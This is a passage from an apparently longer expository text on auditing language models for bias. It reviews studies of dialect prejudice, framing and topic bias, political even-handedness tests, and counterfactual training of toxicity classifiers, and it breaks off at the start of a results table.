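Sociolinguists have run tests like this on people since at least 1960. In a matched guise experiment, listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects, sometimes by the same speaker, and judge the speaker's character. Listeners who hear African American English guess that the speaker is Black more often than chance, and they apply racial stereotypes to the speaker.

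Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the method to language models. They put a tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability of each possible next word, such as "lazy" or "intelligent". In one tweet, bad dreams "be feelin too real", and in its standard version they "feel too real". The prompts never mention race. For pairs with the same meaning, the association between a word $x$ and the dialect is an average log ratio:

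$$q(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{P(x\mid a_i)}{P(x\mid s_i)}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the prompt with the $i$-th tweet in African American English, and $s_i$ is the prompt with its standard version. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.02 after the first and 0.01 after the second, that pair contributes 0.69. A positive average means the model links the word more strongly with African American English.

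Hofmann and colleagues used two sets of tweets. The first paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with standard English versions that had the same meaning. The second had unrelated tweets in the two dialects. The paired tweets isolate grammar and vocabulary, but the unpaired ones are closer to real hiring, where applicants don't send the same text and people who speak different dialects often write about different things.

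The study tested twelve versions of five models (GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), the newest from 2023, so its results describe older models. It took its adjectives from a series of studies, starting in 1933, that asked Americans to pick traits for ethnic groups. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked the same five adjectives most strongly with African American English: dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant and lazy. Three of these were also among the five that people had most often picked for African Americans in 1933. When the models matched speakers with 84 occupations, the occupations they linked least with the dialect mostly require a degree, such as psychologist and professor. Cook, soldier and guard were among those they linked with it most.

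Hofmann and colleagues also tested the model on two hypothetical trials in which a tweet was the only evidence. In one, the model had to convict or acquit a person accused of an unspecified crime. In the other, it had to sentence a murderer to life in prison or death. The 2024 preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, gives a breakdown of the results. AAE stands for African American English and SAE for Standard American English.

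| | Convicted, AAE | Convicted, SAE | Sentenced to death, AAE | Sentenced to death, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 68.7% | 62.1% | 27.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |
| All models, paired tweets | 67.6% | 59.1% | 27.3% | 24.3% |
| All models, unpaired tweets | 70.9% | 68.2% | 28.4% | 19.9% |

These figures show that the way a person writes could change a model's decision when it had no relevant evidence. They don't predict what would happen in a real court, because the tweets had nothing to do with any crime. Hofmann and colleagues pooled the two sets of tweets because the results pointed the same way, but the sizes of the gaps differed. The gap in convictions was 8.5 points with paired tweets and 2.7 with unpaired ones, while the gap in death sentences was 3.0 and 8.5 points, respectively. So the choice of what to hold equal affects the result even when the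 prompt never mentions race.

### Prejudice or bad spelling?

To test whether the models reacted badly to any unusual English, Hofmann and colleagues measured stereotype strength, or how much more strongly a model links a dialect with the adjectives from the 1933 stereotype than with the other adjectives on the list. It was 0.029 for short stories translated into African American English, 0.015 for Appalachian English and 0.006 for Indian English. The figure for Indian English could be due to chance.

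They also damaged standard tweets by inserting, deleting and replacing letters and words at random. The damaged tweets had a stereotype strength of 0.048, compared with 0.097 for real tweets in African American English. The models found the damaged tweets much harder to predict, so difficulty with the text can't explain the stronger stereotypes about the dialect. But random errors still produced about half the effect, so, as with the paraphrase baselines described earlier, the difference of 0.049 is a better measure of prejudice against this dialect than 0.097. It may be slightly too low, because random damage sometimes reproduces a feature of the dialect, such as a missing "is".

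The best evidence that the models reacted to the dialect comes from changing one grammatical feature at a time. Using "be" for habitual actions, as in "she be drinking", had the largest effect (0.111). Dropping the -s from "she sings" had a small effect (0.013), and a made-up error that isn't part of the dialect, "he am going", had none. Sentences with several features of the dialect also produced stronger stereotypes than sentences with one. However, Hofmann and colleagues ran most of these controls only on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, and none on GPT-4, so we know less about why GPT-4 convicted more speakers of the dialect.

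### When the prompt names race

When the prompt described someone as Black, GPT-4's five strongest associations were passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic and brilliant. For people who wrote in African American English, they were suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude and ignorant. A tester who swapped "Black" and "White" would have found flattering associations with Black people and would not have learned how GPT-4 might judge Jones's note.

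Hofmann and colleagues attribute much of this contrast to training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. They compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without this step, with GPT-3.5. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favorability of the top adjectives for Black people rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For speakers of African American English, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be due to chance. The gap between the two grew from about 0.9 to 2.1. Human feedback made the model look much less prejudiced in tests that name race, with little or no change in its prejudice against the dialect.

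Their explanation is that developers know about open racism and remove it, while the usual feedback data contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects alike. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one pair of models, and OpenAI also changed other things between them.

The contrast also makes it unclear what dialect tests measure. Weinberger's account of signals implies that different signs of race should have similar effects if a model is responding to race. Here the word "Black" and the dialect had opposite effects, so at least one of those effects must have involved something besides race. Part of the dialect's effect may come from prejudice against nonstandard speech in general. The models' adjectives for the dialect included "ignorant" and "lazy" from the 1933 list but not "musical" and "religious", two words that would be harder to explain as reactions to grammar.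 But the models also linked the dialect with jobs such as singer and comedian, which fits a stereotype about Black Americans in particular.

Research on German supports the idea of a general prejudice. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) paired sentences in seven regional dialects, including Bavarian, with standard German versions. Every model they tested associated the dialects with negative traits and showed the same bias in its decisions. Telling a model that someone spoke a dialect produced more bias than showing it text in the dialect. Naming the group therefore doesn't always lead to a kinder answer, and models may have safeguards against bias about race but not about region or speech.

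It may not matter much to Jones whether the model is biased against Black people or against everyone who writes as he does. Either way, he loses the interview for a reason that has little to do with most jobs. The difference matters more to whoever writes the norm, because a rule against racial bias would cover only the first case, while a rule about dialect would cover both.

### Later models

Later models show the bias too. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, gave the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. Even when given one tweet at a time, they rated the standard versions higher on the positive traits and lower on the negative ones. The difference was largest for traits close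 to writing style, such as being articulate, where it was 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations. It was below 0.2 for determination.

When a model received both versions together, the gap usually widened. DeepSeek's average difference grew by about half, and the difference became large for every trait except determination. This is worrying for hiring, because employers who use a model to rank applicants are asking for this kind of comparison. An auditor who tests applications one at a time could miss some of the bias that appears when the model draws up a shortlist.

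The increase may not be the same size in hiring, though. The two tweets in each pair have the same content, so they differ almost only in dialect, while real cover notes differ in many other ways. Some other versions of Llama also had smaller gaps than Llama 3.1 8B in the side-by-side test.

Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which dialect each tweet was in. This increased the bias of DeepSeek and the GPT-4 model in side-by-side comparisons. They present the result as contrary to Hofmann's, but the two don't really conflict, because Hofmann's prompts named a race and these named a dialect. The result agrees with the German study. A model that has learned to describe Black people favorably may still associate African American English with a lack of sophistication.

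Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared users who state their identity with users whose dialect suggests it. Users asked two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, for short completions of sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. Some stated in Standard English that they were Black, White or Singaporean. Others said nothing about themselves and wrote the request in African American English, Singlish (a variety of English spoken in Singapore) or Standard English.

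Gemma failed to complete the task more often for users who said they were Black than for those who said they were White. It nearly always answered users of either dialect, and those answers were closer to the Wikipedia text the sentences came from but more negative in tone. Haq and Saldías conclude that stating an identity triggers the model's safety training, while using a dialect bypasses it.

A simpler explanation, based on the paper's own counts, is that leaving out the personal statement seems to have made most of the difference. Gemma's failures were about as rare for users who wrote plain Standard English and said nothing about themselves as for users who wrote African American English. Almost all of the failures were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and very few were safety refusals. Compared with those Standard English users, the users of African American English got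 answers that were slightly further from Wikipedia and slightly more negative. The Singlish users got answers that were closer to Wikipedia but also more negative.

The study still shows why one test of identity can't replace another. A stated race and a dialect affected Gemma differently, and the same dialect could improve an answer on one measure and worsen it on another. The evidence on refusals comes from Gemma alone, because Qwen never refused. All the models in these later studies are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the studies show that dialect bias persisted in models after GPT-4, but not whether the newest models have it.

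### What a rewrite changes

These tests find bias that a name swap would miss, but most of them also use swaps, changing the dialect instead of the name. A defender of counterfactual testing can fairly blame the choice to test only identity words, rather than the method of comparing pairs. A norm could cover dialect too and require the same interview decision for both versions of Jones's note.

Dialect is much harder to swap than a name, however. It affects verbs, vocabulary and spelling throughout the note, so two good translators would produce different versions of it.

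They would also have trouble keeping the meaning the same. In "I be helping kids with their reading on Saturdays", "be" indicates that Jones does this regularly. "I am helping kids" could describe a temporary arrangement. "I usually help kids" keeps the habit but suggests that he sometimes doesn't turn up. "I help kids" is probably the closest, although it may sound more formal than he intended. A model, like an employer who cares about reliability, could reasonably respond to some of these differences.

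A reward model predicts which answers people will prefer, and developers use its scores to train language models on human feedback. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested seventeen reward models. When software translated prompts and answers into African American English, the models' scores matched the recorded preferences about four percentage points less often on average. All seventeen also scored the standard versions higher than the translated ones.

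This seems to explain why human feedback failed to remove the prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found, but the reward models may have penalized awkward writing more than the dialect. The software applied fixed rules for grammar and spelling, and speakers of the dialect rated texts with the spelling rules applied at only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. With pairs written by people, only six of the seventeen reward models favored Standard English, while nine favored African American English and two showed no reliable preference. This second test scored the texts without any prompt, which is a weakness, but it leaves little support for a general claim that reward models penalize African American English.

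Using a language model as the translator doesn't solve the problem. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, asked three models to write in the dialect and compared the results with people's interviews and tweets. Llama 3 used habitual "be" only 14 percent as often as people did. When the models invented life stories for Black speakers, they often added absent fathers, gangs and poverty. If a tester asked such a model to rewrite Baker's note in the dialect, it might also change details about the applicant.

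One way to check a translation is to translate it back. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* describes 17,479 real tweets that a Google model translated into Standard English and then back into African American English. Six open models labeled every version as positive, negative or neutral. To reduce the effect of translation errors, the main analysis kept only tweets whose two African American English versions got the same label and whose back-translations native speakers judged natural. The Standard English version got a different label from those two in 13 to 48 percent of cases, depending on the model.

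The upper figure is less alarming than it looks. The published agreement rates imply that Llama-3.1-70B, the model with the highest figure, gave different labels to the two African American English versions of a tweet about 47 percent of the time. It gave different labels to the original and the standard version 53 percent of the time, so most of its changes probably reflect general instability. Gemma-3 had the lowest figure, but its changes are better evidence of an effect of dialect. It relabeled roughly 3 percent of tweets when the dialect stayed the same and 15 percent when the dialect changed. (These estimates are rough because the agreement rates come from different subsets of the tweets.)

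A tester can avoid translation by using notes that people wrote in each dialect, as Hofmann and colleagues did with their unpaired tweets. But this compares two groups of texts instead of swapping the dialect of a single text. If applicants who write in African American English get fewer interviews, the cause could be the dialect or what they chose to write about. Translated pairs control for content, but one note in each pair is artificial. A sensible audit would use both methods, have people who speak the dialect do the translating, and place more trust in gaps that appear with both.

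### The same answer or an adapted one?

Even with a perfect translation, whoever writes the norm has to decide whether the outputs should be equal. For an interview decision, the answer depends on the job. If Jones is applying to drive a truck, the dialect of his note is as irrelevant as his name. If the job is writing letters to a bank's customers, the employer may need someone who can write Standard English. The note is weak evidence of whether Jones can, because many people use one dialect with friends and another at work. The employer could list this requirement as an exception to the norm and test the skill with a writing exercise. The exception would not justify inferring from his dialect that Jones is lazy or dishonest.

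Kondapally and colleagues caution that similar scores for the two dialects aren't enough to define fairness, because a model might still treat Black speech as inferior. For example, it could give both notes the same score for professionalism but call one surprisingly well expressed. This worry is smaller for a yes-or-no decision. Jones mainly wants the interview, so a rule that gives him the same chance with either version of the note protects him from most of the harm.

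The case for equality is weaker when Jones is the user. Suppose he asks a chatbot to finish his cover note. A chatbot that completes it in the same Standard English, whichever dialect he starts in, follows the swap rule perfectly, but it replaces his way of writing with someone else's if he starts in another dialect.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* objects to this behavior. After an opening in African American English, all six models gave a higher probability to a continuation in standard English than to one in the same dialect. The results varied more when the models had to choose between the two. Phi-4 picked the standard continuation 60 percent of the time, while Gemma-3 picked the matching dialect 63 percent of the time. Mire and colleagues found that reward models also tended to favor standard replies, even when the user had written in African American English.

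A chatbot that answers people in their own dialect can also go wrong. Given what Dunlap and McCoy found, Jones might get a caricature of how he speaks. He may also want Standard English for this note, since he knows employers can be prejudiced. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users found unrequested corrections hurtful, and other research in which they wanted to choose when a model uses the dialect. Mire and colleagues do not say which dialect a model should use, and call for more work with speakers of African American English.

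The most defensible norm would require equal substance and let the user choose the dialect. Jones should get advice as accurate and thorough as anyone else's, and the chatbot should be just as willing to help him. If he asks it to fix typos, it should leave "I be helping" alone, but if he asks it to make the note suit a bank, it should rewrite the sentence and tell him what it changed. A tester can check the substance by sending the same request in two dialects and comparing the facts and advice in the answers. To check how the chatbot handled dialect, the tester has to see whether it did what the user asked, because the right answers to the two versions may differ in almost every word.

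## Checking for bias in topic and framing

A norm that covered both names and dialects would still compare a model's responses to two versions of a text. This comparison can miss two kinds of bias entirely.

### Two ways to score zero

Suppose a chatbot answers questions about migration, and a tester measures how much of each answer is about crime. Call this share $f(x,g)$, where $x$ is the question and $g$ is the group it mentions. The share has a part that is the same for every group and a part that depends on the group:

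$$f(x,g)=s(x)+d(x,g).$$

An identity swap subtracts one share from another, so the common part disappears:

$$f(x,g)-f(x,g')=d(x,g)-d(x,g').$$

If a user asks how Mexican migrants affect wages and 40 percent of the answer is about crime, the chatbot passes the identity-swap test as long as the answer about Canadian migrants is also 40 percent about crime. Every sentence in both answers may be true, because the bias is in the framing, meaning which aspects of a subject a text selects and stresses.

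If a model brings up crime when asked about migrants, a tester might catch this bias by asking the same question about retirees. The answer would probably contain less about crime, but someone would have to justify using retirees as the comparison. Other questions, such as whether the government should issue more work visas, don't name a group that a tester could sensibly replace.

The second kind of bias arises when people ask about different things. Suppose a legal-information chatbot refuses 10 percent of questions about immigration status and 2 percent of questions about renting a home, whoever is asking. If $r(t)$ is the refusal rate for topic $t$, the refusal rate for a group $g$ is

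$$R_g=\sum_t P(t\mid g)\,r(t).$$

Suppose a chatbot refuses 10 percent of questions about immigration and 2 percent of questions about renting. Changing the user's name or birthplace never changes an answer, so the chatbot follows the swap rule perfectly. If 70 percent of foreign-born users' questions are about immigration and the rest are about renting, it refuses $0.7\times10+0.3\times2=7.6$ percent of them. If 30 percent of native-born users' questions are about immigration and the rest are about renting, it refuses $0.3\times10+0.7\times2=4.4$ percent of them. The chatbot therefore refuses foreign-born users about 70 percent more often, even though it follows the rule.

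This has the same structure as the Berkeley admissions data, with topics in place of departments, and it raises the same question of whether the gap is justified. The extra refusals may be right if many of the immigration questions ask for help with forged documents, but they are a form of disparate impact if the chatbot simply treats the word "deportation" as a sign of danger. A tester has to know what each group asks about to find the gap. Eloundou and colleagues sent the same prompts under different stored names, which removes any difference in topic between groups.

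### Equally stereotyped

An audit in Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth's *Position* (2026) shows that a small gap between groups can coexist with frequent stereotypes. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote 3,200 texts about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. Each prompt asked for a description of a job applicant, the continuation of a story, a personnel memo or bullet points about a workplace incident.

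Across all four kinds of text, the groups differed by at most six percentage points on any measure. But the rate of stereotype keywords varied with the kind of text. The highest rate for any group was 23 percent in the stories, 13 percent in the incident reports, 6.5 percent in the applicant descriptions and 4 percent in the memos. An auditor who flagged any rate above 5 percent would flag all four groups in the stories and none in the memos.

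Vladimirova and colleagues argue from these results that the choice of prompt can determine an audit's outcome. The results are weaker evidence of cancellation, because the six-point figure pools all four kinds of text and the groups may have differed more in the stories. A keyword count also can't distinguish a story that repeats a stereotype from one that challenges it.

The model almost never refused, but Vladimirova and colleagues warn that many audits discard refusals as missing data. For the legal chatbot, discarding them would remove the entire difference between foreign-born and native-born users. They cite Khorramrouz and Levy, who found that refusal rates can also vary with the group a prompt mentions. An identity swap can detect differences based on the group mentioned if the tester counts refusals.

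### Bias about an issue

Some texts express a slant without describing anyone whose identity a tester could change. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of slant in writing assistance. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 requests, such as "write a blog about", from real chatbot conversations. They worded each issue neutrally, positively and negatively, for instance "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining every request with every wording of each issue gave 2,490,576 prompts, of which they used 636,000.

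Eight models from 2024 answered each of these prompts five times. One of the eight, Llama 3.1 70B, then rated every text, including its own, on a five-point scale from entirely favorable to entirely unfavorable, with a separate category for refusals. When the prompts were worded neutrally, at least half of each model's texts on an issue received the same rating for more than 70 percent of the issues.

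That figure includes consistently neutral ratings, so it makes the bias look larger than it is. GPT-4o mini had a majority rating on 180 issues. It was neutral on 69 of them, including the ethics of abortion, and consistently leaned one way on the other 111. Some of those slants are desirable, since 25 of the 212 issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy. Even if all 25 are among the 111, 86 other issues remain. For example, GPT-4o mini wrote favorably about gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, both of which divide Americans.

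Users could usually override the slant by asking. When told to, GPT-4o mini wrote favorably on 167 issues and unfavorably on 197, though it often added a point for the other side. The more favorable its texts were by default, the harder it was to get an entirely unfavorable one. A user arguing against a position the model favors may therefore get a weaker essay than a user arguing for it.

Comparing models with one another would not have revealed much either. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence between two models' ratings was never above 0.02, meaning the ratings were nearly identical. The clearest exceptions concerned China. Qwen, which was developed there, usually wrote favorably about the country's political system, while the other models leaned more negative. Comparing models can't detect a slant they all share, just as an identity swap can't detect a slant toward all migrants.

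An essay's stance also does not determine its framing. An essay arguing that migrants commit few crimes is favorable to migration, but it still treats migration as a question about crime. IssueBench would record the favorable stance but not the framing. To detect the framing, a tester would also have to record which aspects of the issue each essay covers.

### From half a sentence to a bedtime story

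Developers often rely on short tests because they are easy to run and score. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) tested whether the results carry over to longer texts. Their short test gives a model a phrase such as "accountant is" and compares how likely male and female words are to come next. Their longer tasks were a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be an accountant, a profile of an accountant who uses an AI product, and a paragraph for someone learning English. They used 40 occupations, half mostly male and half mostly female, and generated at least 30 texts per occupation for each task.

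None of these prompts mentions a gender, so an identity swap has nothing to change. The model supplies the gender, and any bias appears only across many texts. Lum and colleagues measured it in three ways. For each occupation, *neutrality* is how far the texts are from an even split between men and women, *skew* is how far men outnumber women in them, and *stereotype* is how far the gender that is more common in the occupation outnumbers the other. They then averaged each measure over the occupations. Three imaginary models show how much the measures can differ.

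| Who appears in the stories | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only men | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only men in mostly male jobs, only women in mostly female jobs | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Men and women equally often in every job | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second model has no overall gender skew because its male engineers balance its female nurses, but a child listening to its stories would never hear about a female engineer.

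Lum and colleagues ranked seven models by the short test and by each longer task. The rank correlations between the short test and the longer tasks averaged 0.12 and ranged from −0.39 to 0.57, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The model that looked least biased on the short test was not the least biased in any of the nine comparisons. Rankings on the longer tasks were also barely correlated with one another, with averages between 0.04 and 0.18.

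With only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. All seven came from two older families, Llama-2 and Flan-PaLM. Lum and colleagues conclude only that there is not yet evidence to justify using the short tests as stand-ins for real use. The same caution applies to identity swaps, although the short test isn't one. An employer who wants a model to write summaries of applicants should test the summaries, because equal answers to a yes-or-no question may reveal little about them.

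### Changing the question

Other studies kept the comparison between groups but changed the model's task, and found bias that common tests had missed. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model that passes explicit tests of bias. In the 2024 preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, GPT-4 correctly answered "not enough info" to 98 percent of questions that invited a stereotype without giving enough evidence. It also treated groups similarly in 70 yes-or-no decisions.

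Bai and colleagues then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words with social groups. They gave a model a list of words and told it to write one of two names after each. Suppose the names are Julia and Ben, and the list has seven words about weddings and seven about offices. The bias score is

$$\text{bias}=\frac{\text{Julia's wedding words}}{\text{all Julia's words}}+\frac{\text{Ben's office words}}{\text{all Ben's words}}-1.$$

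If Julia gets five wedding words and two office words, and Ben gets two wedding words and five office words, the score is $5/7+5/7-1=0.43$. A score of 1 means the words follow the stereotype completely, and 0 means no association. Averaged across eight models, the scores showed bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes. In one example, GPT-4 matched all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black".

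That example is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because "black" is also a color that English speakers associate with gloom. The bias was smaller when the test used African or Arab names, and absent when it used Asian or Hispanic names. The instructions also gave the models no option to assign a word to neither name. Bai and colleagues add that a model with no such associations might not be desirable, since it might be unable to recognize a stereotype.

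Bai and colleagues' decision test is closer to what an employer might do. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then recommended one of them to lead a workshop on weddings and the other to lead one on management. It tended to assign Julia the weddings workshop. In a similar test, it was more likely to recommend a Black candidate for secretary and a White candidate for executive. The bias shrank when the researchers asked about one person at a time. For example, GPT-4 was generally favorable when asked whether female students should study science.

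As with dialect, side-by-side comparison can reveal a bias that separate questions miss. The earlier swap failed because of the choice of question. A tester can correct this by putting two fixed profiles in one prompt, exchanging the names, and checking whether the management workshop goes to the same profile or the same name.

It is less certain whether the word test predicts such decisions. Each one-point increase in GPT-4's bias score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by about 2.7. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its word choices may have influenced the decision that followed. A developer could also remove open bias and leave the associations in place. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that methods for reducing explicit bias may not affect these associations.

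A tester can also look at how a model answers. Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B for career advice. They began each of 30 requests with a statement of the user's age, gender and origin, such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional". Neither model refused any request under any of the eight identities, so both were fair if judged by access alone.

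The researchers then counted hedging words, such as "might" and "perhaps", and measured politeness and sentiment. GPT-4 hedged more with younger men born in the United States (0.73 hedges per 100 words) than with older women born there (0.40). In an answer of about 150 words, the difference is roughly half a hedge. Llama's answers were less positive for older immigrant women than for younger immigrant men.

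The evidence for these differences is weak. Eight identities make 28 pairs for each model and measure, and the smallest $p$-value reported among the largest gaps is 0.012. A standard correction for 28 comparisons would require a value below about 0.002. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons and call the results exploratory. The study's design is more useful than its results, because it shows that swapping identities can test how a model answers as well as whether it answers. However, the swap would find no difference if GPT-4 gave everyone equally timid advice.

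### Swapping the viewpoint

Developers have used a related design to test for political bias, changing the political view in a request instead of the person's identity. These tests also serve a political purpose. In July 2025, an executive order sought to keep "woke" AI systems out of the US government, though it was unclear how companies could comply, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests that autumn, and Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's to the administration's campaign.

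Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt in a pair might ask for an essay supporting the Democrats' approach to healthcare, and the other for one supporting the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model engaged with both requests in similar depth and with similarly strong evidence. A model would score badly if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Separate measures recorded whether the model refused and whether it acknowledged opposing views.

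The even-handedness scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. These rankings partly reflect the test setup, because Anthropic instructed the Claude models to be even-handed but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any such general instructions.

The choice of grader matters too, though less. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92 percent of individual judgments, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85 percent. But agreement between models doesn't show that they are right. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer looked helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Whether such a pair counts as even-handed depends on the grader's standard for what an answer should give the user.

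A viewpoint swap can also miss a framing bias that both responses share. If a model writes one essay for more migration and one for less, and both are mostly about crime, the essays may be equal in depth and evidence. The test can detect that the model helps one side more than the other, but not that it has narrowed the debate for both.

Deciding which viewpoints are counterparts is also harder than swapping two names. "Argue for the Democrats' health policy" and "Argue for the Republicans' health policy" are a natural pair in a country with two main parties. A German tester would have several parties to choose from and no obvious opposite for any of them. Policies are hard to pair too. The opposite of "taxes should rise" might be that they should fall or that they should stay the same, and these are not equally easy to defend.

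Even prompts that are clear opposites may not warrant equally strong answers. One prompt might ask for research showing that a policy works, and the other for research showing that it fails. If most studies point one way, a model could make the two answers equally strong only by exaggerating one case or weakening the other. Such pairs are the political version of asymmetric counterfactuals. Anthropic also wants Claude to be accurate, and to represent several perspectives where there is no factual or moral consensus, so whoever builds the pairs has to judge where consensus exists.

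OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) relies less on matched pairs. It covers 100 topics with five questions each, ranging from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative, and the questions on a topic differ in more than political slant. For the US border with Mexico, the mildly liberal question is why conservatives oppose immigrants coming across it, which calls for an explanation of other people's views. The mildly conservative question is about the biggest costs of an open border, which calls for the downsides of a policy.

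A model grades each of the two answers separately for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side too heavily, and refusing without good reason. Because the grader doesn't compare the answers, it can detect a slant that appears in all of them. By this measure, the GPT-5 models were about 30 percent less biased than their predecessors.

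Differences between the two political sides are hard to interpret without matched questions. OpenAI found that strongly liberal prompts pulled its models further from objectivity than strongly conservative ones did. The models may be more receptive to liberal views, or the liberal prompts may have been more provocative. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics.

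### Balanced compared with what?

Identity swaps can serve as evidence about fairness, or as one rule among several, even though they weren't designed to find bias in topic and framing. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether employers treated applicants differently by name, and their audit isn't flawed because it didn't measure how newspapers wrote about migration. A developer can run a swap test and add a table of refusals by topic, a check on who appears in stories, and a measure of political stance. But anyone who defends swaps this way accepts that a model can pass every swap and still be unfair, so they can't also define fairness as equal output.

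The additional measures also need something that a swap does not. In a swap, each output is the standard for the other, so a tester can require the same answer for Jones and Baker without knowing what the ideal answer is. When the two answers share a slant, the tester needs an outside standard $b(x)$ for how much of a balanced answer would be about crime. The bias is then

$$f(x,g)-b(x)=\bigl(s(x)-b(x)\bigr)+d(x,g),$$

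and the common part no longer cancels. If a balanced answer about wages would be 5 percent about crime, the chatbot that spends 40 percent on it is 35 points too high for Mexican and Canadian migrants alike. But the result is only as good as the 5 percent.

Public opinion is one possible standard. Röttger and colleagues took 20 of their issues and compared the models with Democratic and Republican users of iSideWith, a website where volunteers vote on political questions. They scored support from −1 (all against) to 1 (all for). The models were closer to Democrats on 17 issues, and their average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. The volunteers aren't a random sample of voters, and the 20 issues may not represent American politics, so these figures indicate a leaning but don't measure it precisely.

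Whether a model counts as biased also depends heavily on the standard. On legalizing same-sex marriage, the largest models from the four families scored between 0.91 and 0.95, close to Democrats and far from Republicans, who scored −0.24. Against a standard of strict neutrality, which is 0, this is almost the greatest bias possible. Someone who regards same-sex marriage as a basic right may think 0 would be the biased score. On the death penalty, the models scored about −0.5, while even Democrats were split almost equally, at −0.04. For domestic violence, hardly anyone would accept either neutrality or an average of opinions as the standard.

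OpenAI bases its test on its own rules for model behavior, which its staff used to write reference answers and grading instructions. This makes the standard explicit, and even the reference answers did not get perfect scores. But a user who disagrees with the company about which perspectives are legitimate will also disagree with the grades. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

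Publishing the choices would at least let others examine them. Vladimirova and colleagues propose that anyone who claims to have made a model fairer should publish a *Fairness Card* listing the prompts, groups, sampling settings, scoring method, treatment of refusals, and kinds of harm the test covers. They concede that a developer could still choose prompts that make its model look fair, and that a card can't settle what fairness requires. But a reader could see from the card that a test of personnel memos had left out the stories.

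For narrow questions, a developer can write a norm that many people would accept. For example, the migration chatbot might be required to discuss crime in an answer about wages only if the user brings it up, and a tester could count violations without swapping identities. It would be much harder to write a norm for the question of whether migration is good for a country, because people who disagree about migration often disagree about whether crime belongs in the answer.

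## Training a model to obey the swap rule

A developer can build a swap test into training, but the model may then obey the rule only for the words on the test's list and the outputs that were scored. Early experiments with text classifiers had this problem, and later work on language models has only partly solved it.

### Three ways to equalize scores

Garg and colleagues trained toxicity classifiers on Wikipedia comments and compared three methods. They used 35 identity words in training and held back 12 others to test whether the effect would carry over to them.

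*Blindness* replaces every listed word with the same placeholder before the classifier reads the comment. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" become the same text, so they must get the same score.

*Counterfactual augmentation* adds swapped copies of the comments to the training data and gives each copy the original's label. If raters labeled a comment about straight people non-toxic, the classifier is also trained on the comment with "gay" in it, labeled non-toxic. The method does not require the two scores to match, but the extra examples should weaken the classifier's association between "gay" and abuse.

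*Counterfactual logit pairing* penalizes the difference directly. A logit is another name for log odds. If $g(x)$ is the classifier's logit for comment $x$, and $J$ is the ordinary penalty for disagreeing with the human label $y$, training minimizes

$$\sum_x J(f(x),y)+\lambda\sum_x \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\Phi(x)}\,|g(x)-g(x')|.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much equality counts relative to accuracy. The original classifier scored the "gay" sentence at 0.98 and the "straight" sentence at 0.02, a gap of 7.8 in log odds. With $\lambda=5$, that gap adds a penalty of 39, while the ordinary penalty for scoring a harmless comment at 0.98 is about 4. The classifier can remove the larger penalty by giving both sentences the same score, and after training it scored both at 0.14.

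| Method | Gap, trained words | Gap, new words | Gap in toxic comments caught |
|---|---|---|---|
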